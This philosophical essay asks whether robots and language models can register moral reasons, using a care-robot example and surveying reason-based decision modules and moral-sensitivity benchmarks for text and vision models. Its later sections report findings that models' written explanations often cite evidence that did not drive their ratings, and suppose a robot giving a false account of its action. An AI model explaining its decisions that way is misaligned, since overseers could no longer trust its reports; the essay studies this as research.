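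The comparison with the blind man also leaves out what he infers from directions. If someone tells him to keep left, he knows there is probably something on the right to avoid. He takes the directions as a sign of a reason, even if he doesn't know what the reason is. Nothing in the description of the machine suggests that it takes the recorded decisions as a sign of anything.

### Learning from people's verdicts

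Gudmunsen suggests that many real systems also defer, including those that learn from a supervisor's feedback and perhaps language models. The worry is that such a system tracks what people say is a reason rather than the reason itself.

Training a system to optimise an objective doesn't by itself mean that the system tracks only that objective. Someone who learns about mushrooms from an expert's labels starts by tracking what the expert says. After a few years she may notice that he has put a death cap in the wrong basket, which shows that she is now tracking the mushrooms themselves.

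Suppose the nurses who rate a robot tend to overlook pain in patients who don't complain. A robot that has learned to predict the ratings will overlook it too, while one that has learned to respond to pain will help the quiet patients, even though this never earned it higher ratings. The two robots may behave identically with patients who complain loudly, so the hospital can't tell from good ratings there which kind it has. It would have to look at cases where the nurses were wrong, perhaps by asking the quiet patients later how they had felt.

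### Evolving an artificial agent

Gudmunsen proposes to avoid both deference and design by letting artificial agents evolve. Researchers have tried something like this on a small scale with Avida, a simulation in which digital organisms mutate and compete. In 2011, Clune and colleagues added a possible mutation that made an organism help others with similar genomes, to its own disadvantage. These organisms did better than both ordinary ones and those that helped everyone.

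Gudmunsen thinks this falls short of even the simplest animal morality, and that Avida's designers control too much. Gudmunsen proposes that the organisms instead evolve in a simulated world with its own physics, changing climates and competing species, where the designers leave as much as possible to automatic processes. If the designers generated 10,000 worlds, they would have to choose one at random, because choosing the one most likely to produce brains might make them the source of what its inhabitants did.

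Gudmunsen expects cooperation to evolve in such a world because it is useful in so many environments. The ability to think about reasons using concepts is less likely to appear, since only one species on Earth has evolved it. Gudmunsen suggests that engineers might have to supply this ability some other way, which could compromise the agents' autonomy.

This might be a way to produce responsible machines, if Gudmunsen is right about autonomy, but it is less clear that it would help a machine to register reasons. An organism that helps others with similar genomes may do so as a sprinkler responds to smoke. Evolved agents might also have no interest in a hospital patient's pain, since nothing in their world need have depended on it. That would matter less for Gudmunsen's own purpose, which is to give philosophers a non-human point of view to compare with theirs.

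### Pain and a recorded allergy

Engineers can write reasons into a system instead of hoping that it will pick them up from ratings or evolution. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this for a system that learns by reward. In its example, an agent earns rewards for delivering a package quickly across a narrow bridge. Someone being on the bridge is a reason to wait, and someone drowning is a reason to pull them out. A separate module works out what the agent ought to do and removes every action that conflicts with it. The agent then looks for the highest reward among the remaining actions.

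The module uses a logic that the philosopher John Horty developed, in which reasons are default rules. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) describes default reasoning as drawing plausible conclusions from incomplete information when there is no explicit evidence against them. A default rule therefore supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it.

The same logic can be applied to a care robot whose patient is in pain and has a recorded allergy to the painkiller. The robot has three kinds of information:

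- **Facts:** the patient is in pain, she has a recorded allergy, and the robot can't both give the drug and withhold it.
- **Default rules:** δ₁ is "pain → give the drug", and δ₂ is "allergy → withhold the drug".
- **Priority:** δ₁ < δ₂, so the allergy rule ranks above the pain rule.

To find out what it should do, the robot considers every set of rules that it could act on. For each set, it adds the conclusions of those rules to the facts, then checks each of its rules in three ways. A rule is *triggered* if its "if" part now holds. It is *conflicted* if its conclusion is now ruled out. It is *defeated* if the conclusion of a triggered rule with higher priority rules out its conclusion. A rule is *binding* if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. The robot may act on a set only if the set contains exactly the binding rules.

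| Rules the robot might act on | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both | Neither | δ₁ | δ₂ |
| δ₁ (pain) | Both | δ₂ | δ₁ | None |
| δ₂ (allergy) | Both | δ₁ | δ₁ | δ₂ |
| Both | Both | Both | δ₁ | None |

The first and last columns match only in the third row, so the robot ought to withhold the drug. If the patient had no allergy, δ₂ would not be triggered, the pain rule would bind, and the robot ought to give the drug. The pain rule is still triggered when the allergy defeats it, which fits the idea that her pain still counts in favour of the drug.

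A robot that had both rules but did not rank them would find two acceptable sets, one with each rule. Baum and colleagues would have it choose between them at random. If it gave the drug, a "moral judge", who could be a nurse, would tell it it should have withheld the drug because of the allergy. The robot would then rank the allergy rule above the pain rule.

The rules also allow some flexibility. Suppose δ₁ is the rule "pain → relieve the pain" and there is a heat pad in the cupboard. The robot can now follow both rules, so both are binding, and it will fetch the heat pad.

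But priorities are cruder than a nurse's judgement. A rule with higher priority defeats any number of lower ones, so several good reasons to give the drug can never together outweigh a recorded allergy that once caused a mild rash. Someone would have to write separate rules for mild and serious allergies.

### Who understands the rules

Unlike the logging robot, which only stores sentences about pain, the robot with default rules has rules that change which actions it can take. If someone asks why it withheld the drug, it can cite the allergy, and the allergy rule did block the drug.

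*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) says that agents of this kind can "recognize normative reasons", which they represent as propositions about morally relevant facts. But the logging robot can also represent the proposition that the patient is in pain. So if the new robot recognises her pain as a reason, that recognition consists in the rule and the way the robot uses it.

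A sceptic could say that only the designers understand the rule. Gudmunsen's thesis opens with a passage from John Searle, who held in 1980 that a computer's symbols have meaning only in the minds of those who program and use it. If someone replaced the word "pain" with "Tuesday" throughout the robot's program, the module would derive the same conclusions. That doesn't settle the question, because a brain doesn't contain the word "pain" either. The symbol's connection to the patient, and to what the robot does for her, matters more.

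In the design by Baum and colleagues, people supply most of these connections. They give the agent the morally relevant facts as labels and a list of the movements that count as waiting or rescuing. Baum and colleagues leave it to later work to have the agent learn that list itself. The agent also accepts whatever the judge says. If a confused judge told the care robot to withhold the drug because the patient's blanket was blue, the robot would add a rule about blue blankets. Baum and colleagues recognise this kind of problem. They distinguish an action that the agent's own reasons support from one that the reasons there actually are support, and say that learning will make the two match only if the feedback is good.

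Some of the same researchers later put a similar module into a larger system called GRACE. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI therapist as its example. One part of the system determines which kinds of action are permissible, a second selects the most effective of these, and a third blocks anything impermissible. The researchers treat the system as if it were a moral agent but don't claim that it is one.

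Sarma is unimpressed by GRACE because its optimising part still can't govern itself and needs something outside it to restrain it. But Sarma counts people as governing themselves when one part of their brain overrides another. If that counts as self-government in people, it is hard to see why it couldn't count in a system made of several parts. Sarma also allows that it is an open question, for each design, whether a non-optimising part could supply a real boundary.

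Being able to hold itself back wouldn't give the robot much idea of why an allergy matters. Suppose the patient's file records an allergy to penicillin, but the robot receives only the label "allergy". A nurse would see that a penicillin allergy is no reason to withhold morphine. The robot would withhold it, and would cite the allergy if anyone asked why. After a correction it could have a separate rule for penicillin, but it might need another if the next patient was allergic to strawberries.

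## What tests of present AI systems show

A language model that reads a patient's whole file can find out that her allergy is to penicillin, while a robot that receives only the label "allergy" can't. Many newer models can also look at a photograph of her. Researchers have tested what such models do with such information, mostly by giving them short moral problems. These tests can look for abilities that should come with awareness of a reason, though researchers can't observe the awareness directly.

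Suppose they want to know whether a model registers a patient's pain as a reason to give her a painkiller. They could measure:

1. whether the model picks out her pain when someone asks which facts matter
2. whether its decision changes when her pain changes, and stays the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as the colour of her blanket
3. whether the reason it gives for its decision is the one that produced the decision

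A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. If engineers gave the logging robot a chatbot that named the pain whenever a visitor asked what matters, the robot still wouldn't fetch anything. A robot whose pain detector is wired to its arm acts differently when the pain changes, but it can't say why.

An invented example shows why the second measurement needs both sorts of change. Researchers write 100 pairs of cases in which only one of the two patients has asked to stay awake, and 100 pairs that differ only in wording. One model changes its decision in 80 of the pairs with a request and in 30 of the reworded pairs. Adding a request also changes the wording, and wording alone changed the decision 30 times in 100, so the request itself may account for only about 50 of the 80 changes. A second model changes its decision in 60 of the pairs with a request and in 2 of the reworded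 pairs. The request probably explains nearly all of those 60 changes, though this model would look worse than the first if researchers counted only the pairs with a request.

Even the difference between the two numbers can be misleading. A model that started giving the sedating drug *because* the patient had asked to stay awake would also have changed its decision. Sometimes a relevant feature should not change the decision. If the patient has a dangerous allergy to the drug, a nurse will withhold it whether the pain is mild or severe, though severe pain is a stronger reason to give it. Asking the model to rate each option, rather than just answer yes or no, would help to reveal that the reason had become stronger.

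### Imitation

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a good answer may just be an imitation of what people have written. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in their 2026 roadmap for evaluating moral competence in language models. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments underneath. Haas and colleagues therefore distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another difficulty from the roadmap, that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, so a model that notices pain must also notice the other relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones.

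Agreement with people is weak evidence of competence. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares moral questions with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would repeat their mistakes, such as saying that division always makes a number smaller. Disagreement is hard to interpret too. *MM-MoralBench* (2024) reports that more than 20 vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, diverge significantly from human consensus about scenes that combine pictures with dialogue. A model might diverge because it missed a reason, or because it registered the same reasons as people but weighed them differently.

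### Finding what matters among the details

A typical ethics problem leaves out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, so anything it mentions probably matters. It also uses morally loaded words such as "steal" and ends with a choice between two options. A nurse walking onto a ward has to work out what matters and what the options are without this help.

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments in 2025 with six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first, the models and members of the public answered questions about twelve published stories, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the six models did better than the human respondents at identifying the morally relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any question. The second experiment used twelve new stories, with less moral language and with the important facts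 hidden among irrelevant ones. Three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did significantly worse than the human respondents at identifying the morally relevant features in these stories, and the other three did about as well as the humans.

The reversal was not very large. The published estimates imply that GPT-4o's answers to the old stories would win about 58 out of 100 comparisons with the human answers, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to the new stories would win about 41. The comparison was also demanding, since the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the public. Still, the result gives some reason to think that tidy stories make models look more capable than they are. Some of the models may also have been trained on the published stories.

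The same research group got a more encouraging result with newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 short cases. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then did so again after the researchers added something irrelevant, such as an unrelated emotional story, extra details, or an old chat on another subject. If the model was picking out what mattered, its two lists should have much the same content.

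The researchers compared the lists using software that turns text into numbers and scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. Lists from unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, because all such lists sound somewhat alike. Lists from the clean and cluttered versions of the same case scored between 0.80 and 0.86. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. A much smaller and older model did far worse, with some scores no better than those for unrelated cases, so the measure can at least detect a model that loses track of the case.

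The score might not reveal the loss of one crucial fact, because it is an average over the features on a list. In an invented example, a list has ten features, and the list for the cluttered version leaves out only the patient's request to stay awake. If the other nine features still score 0.9 and the request scores 0.6, the average is 0.87. A model could therefore score well and still sedate a patient who wanted to say goodbye to her son. A model could also score well by giving the same vague list every time. Kilov and colleagues accept that stable lists are necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. They rely on earlier studies for evidence that models do well on the clean cases.

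*MoReBench* (2025) measures more directly what models leave out. For this test, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 moral problems. Another language model marked the reasoning of fourteen models from 2025 on half of these problems. On average, the models met 53% of the criteria for identifying what was relevant, 48% of those for explaining how the considerations fit together, and 81% of those for avoiding harmful advice. GPT-5 met 56% of the criteria for identifying what was relevant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 32%.

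Good human answers didn't score very highly either. Expert answers of about 500 words, written to be high quality, averaged 0.53 or 0.55 on the benchmark's overall scale, where 1 is perfect. Smaller models often did better than larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so had more chances to meet a criterion. A nurse who said less might also score lower without having missed anything.

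A model that reliably lists the patient's pain and leaves out her blanket shows part of what Schlosser requires, which is readiness to offer the pain as a justification. It may also say that the pain is a reason, as we would expect on Scanlon's account. But a list doesn't show that the pain would affect the model's choices, so it isn't enough for Lord and Sylvan's account, on which awareness is knowing how to use the pain as a reason. The facsimile problem also remains, because people who write about patients often mention their pain and seldom their blankets. Simple recall can't fully explain success on new and cluttered stories. To succeed on those by imitating people, a model must have learned a good deal about what people count as a reason, but it might use this knowledge only to predict what they would write.

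### From the picture to the decision

Tests with pictures are closest to the situation of the nurse and the robot. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same dilemmas in three forms. In the first, the model read a short text. In the second, it saw a cartoon-like picture that also contained the text of the dilemma. In the third, it described the picture and copied out the text, then decided from its own description.

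One set of dilemmas involved sacrificing some people to save others, with ratios ranging from ten people sacrificed for each one saved to ten saved for each one sacrificed. When Llama 3.2 90B was given the dilemmas as text, its probability of choosing the sacrifice rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 as the ratio of people saved to people sacrificed increased. When it was given them as pictures, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. An older model, LLaVA-v1.6-34B, hardly ever chose the sacrifice when given text and nearly always chose it when given pictures.

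The models could read the pictures. When asked to copy out the text, they did so almost perfectly. And when they decided from their own written descriptions of the pictures, most of them responded to the numbers much as they did with plain text. So a model could read the number of lives in a picture and could respond to that number in a decision, but often didn't respond to it when deciding from the picture itself.

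This is about as close as the experiments come to the logging robot. It supports the objector's claim that a system can detect a feature without treating it as a reason. But the models may still have grasped the reason. When given text, they treated the number of lives as relevant to what to do, so the fault may lie in how information from a picture reaches the decision. The blindsight patient who doesn't reach for her glass of water has a similar problem.

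Responding to the numbers in text is some evidence of competence in Lord and Sylvan's sense, but a model could instead have learned the usual answers from the many arguments online about sacrificing one person to save five. A bigger response to numbers also isn't always better, since many people think it is wrong to sacrifice one person even to save ten. Yang and colleagues also count it as a failure that pictures weakened the models' preferences between groups of people. With text, the models favoured children over adults, women over men, and poor people over rich ones. It isn't obvious that losing the last two preferences makes a decision worse.

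The results also varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent in several experiments, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller. None of the six models tested was among the most capable of 2026, so their failures are poor evidence of how the best models would perform.

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) included some stronger models. People rated how acceptable various actions would be in the situation shown in a picture. In one example, which people rated as neutral, an overheated person accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The written description sounds risky, but the picture shows a hot, uncomfortable person, a worried older adult and a public place in daylight.

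Six models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller ones) rated the same actions. All six scored at least 0.93 out of 1 on a broad measure of how well they ranked the actions. A second test used pairs of actions for the same picture whose average human ratings differed by at least one point on a five-point scale. The models put between 53% and 62% of these pairs in the right order, while guessing would get 50%. A person agreed with the average of the other raters about 72% of the time.

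The models could roughly separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, but had trouble comparing possible actions within a single scene. On average, they were least accurate when people had judged one action from the picture alone but had needed both the picture and the text to judge the other. By Lord and Sylvan's standard, the models have a limited ability to use what a picture shows as a reason.

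The cause of the errors is unclear. A model that ranks the bottle of water too low may have failed to detect that the person is overheated, or it may have detected this but failed to register that it makes accepting the water more reasonable. Only the second mistake would support the objector. Researchers could separate the two by asking the model what the picture shows before asking for a rating, though the question might lead the model to detect a feature it would otherwise have missed. The raters, who were English speakers in the United States and Britain, may also have shared assumptions that people elsewhere would reject.

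*NoRA*, the test with scenes from a first-person camera, is closer still to the nurse's position, because she has to choose an action rather than rate a list of them. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) alters cases made of pictures and text without altering the moral situation, so any change in a model's verdict reflects instability. The same principle would be useful for the nurse's case too, since adding a vase of flowers to the ward shouldn't affect what the robot does about the pain.

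### Whether the reported reason did the work

On Schlosser's account, being ready to cite the pain isn't enough unless it explains the inclination to give the drug. Park and colleagues tested something close to this. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then gave its rating. Another model judged whether the rating, according to that reasoning, depended on the picture, the text or both. The researchers then removed whatever the reasoning seemed to depend on, for example by replacing the picture with a grey patch, and asked for a new rating. Removing the picture often made no difference, even when the reasoning seemed to depend on it. Removing text that the reasoning seemed to depend on changed the rating considerably more often. When the reasoning seemed to depend on both, removing both changed the rating by at least a point in 64% to 79% of cases.

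The models also often gave the picture too little weight in their explanations. For actions that people had judged at least partly from the picture, between 54% and 79% of explanations, depending on the model, relied only on the text or on no clear evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest percentage, although it almost never invented visual details. The model that classified the explanations agreed with human judges on only 71.5% of a sample of 200.

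This suggests that a model can describe a worried stranger in its explanation without the stranger having much effect on its rating. But removing a reason doesn't always show whether someone acted on it. A nurse may give a drug because her patient is grimacing, but if she couldn't see the patient's face, she would still have given it because of the chart. The grimace was her reason, even though removing it wouldn't have changed what she did. To allow for this, researchers would have to remove the other sufficient reasons too, or replace the picture with a different one instead of a grey patch. If the stranger now looked threatening and the rating stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that the picture affected the rating.

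The reasoning that some models produce before their final answer may not reveal their real reasons. *MoReBench* found that the quality of this reasoning was only loosely related to the quality of the final answers. The correlation was 0.47 after adjusting for length and 0.21 without the adjustment, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. With only fourteen models, neither figure was statistically significant. A correlation between scores also can't show whether the reasoning produced any particular answer. For the commercial models, the available text is usually only a summary of the reasoning.

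A more direct experiment would change something inside the model while keeping the picture and the text the same. Suppose engineers find an internal state in the care robot that gets stronger as patients' pain gets worse. They weaken that state while a patient is grimacing, then observe what the robot does and says. If the robot stops offering the drug but still says that it is acting on her pain, its explanation doesn't match its decision. If it stops mentioning the pain but still offers the drug, the state affects its speech more than its choice. If both change together, and equally large changes to other internal states have no such effect, that would be good evidence that the robot meets Schlosser's condition.

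Even then, the engineers would need to know what the state represents. It might stand for the patient's pain, or for how urgently nurses usually respond to a face like hers. The quiet patients whose pain nurses overlook would again help distinguish the two. If the state does track pain, the experiment would show that pain moves the robot to act, but not that the robot thinks of pain as a reason, which Scanlon requires and Arpaly doesn't.

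A robot that gives a false explanation of its action may still have registered the pain, just as a nurse can act on her patient's pain and later tell her supervisor that she was following the schedule. Her false explanation shows only that what she says is poor evidence of why she acted.

### Awareness as a range of abilities

A single clever answer or silly mistake is weak evidence of what a system can generally do. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose assessing awareness in machines with batteries of tasks. They define awareness as a system's abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of goals. This definition doesn't require the system to have experiences, and their proposal leaves open whether a machine could be conscious. Awareness in this sense resembles access consciousness, but it doesn't require a single subject to whom the information is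 available, so it can apply to a swarm of drones as well as to one robot.

They suggest five provisional dimensions for machines with bodies: awareness of space, of time, of the system's own physical state, of its own information processing, and of what it can do. A system can be strong in one and weak in another, so the result is a profile, not a single score. Each ability has to appear reliably across different tasks and persist when conditions get worse or unfamiliar. A thermostat that responds to temperature but can't adapt its response or combine temperature with other information doesn't qualify.

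More awareness isn't always more useful. In an earlier experiment that Meertens and colleagues describe, Lee and others tested a swarm of warehouse robots, varying how precise the robots' information about box locations was and whether they could only detect their own faults or also diagnose them. The robots with the most information of both kinds were not the most efficient.

None of the five dimensions is awareness of reasons, but the method could be extended to it. For the care robot, the tasks might include patients who groan, patients who type, and patients whose pain the robot knows about only from a phone call. Some patients would want the drug, others would want to stay awake, and sometimes the cupboard would contain only a heat pad. A robot that took pain into account sensibly in all these cases would come very close to meeting Lord and Sylvan's account. Its success would also be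 hard to explain as repetition of familiar sentences, especially if the testers included situations that few people have written about.

But such a battery measures how well a robot uses information to pursue its goals, and those goals might be the wrong ones. A warehouse robot might steer round people well, even in poor light or with a damaged wheel, but only because collisions cause delays. The testers would need cases in which hurting somebody caused no delay. If the robot still steered round them, that would be some evidence that it gave weight to the person, not just the delay, or at least that its makers had added a separate rule about people.

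### How much normative competence models have

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) write in *Artificial Persons* that the best current systems can reason well, reflect capably on moral questions and act autonomously on the basis of that reflection. Cosmos Institute is similarly optimistic. Lazar also worked on both studies that Kilov led. This optimism fits the 2026 results better than the 2025 results.

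*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that current language models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. It also treats the failures researchers have found as evidence against robust competence of any kind, even though a model's answers can sometimes be appropriate or persuasive.

Part of this disagreement is about what "competence" should mean, since a model can be good at working out which facts matter in a written case without being concerned about anyone. The rest is about how far success with written cases carries over to other situations. Kilov and colleagues (2026) warn that their results concern reasoning about cases in text, and that nobody can infer moral competence in practice from them. The experiments with pictures somewhat support this warning, although they mostly used weaker models. A hospital considering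 a care robot would learn more from watching it respond to patients than from reading what it writes about them.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny that today's systems are persons in the philosopher John Rawls's sense. A person in this sense has capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, and exercises them over a whole life. They argue that a machine without experiences could in principle have both capacities, but they think this would probably take deliberate design. Registering that a patient's pain is a reason to open a cupboard requires much less. A system that lasted only a few minutes could hardly have a conception of the good over a complete life, but it might have time to notice that the patient was in pain, count her pain as a reason to give her the drug, and put the drug back when she asked to stay awake.
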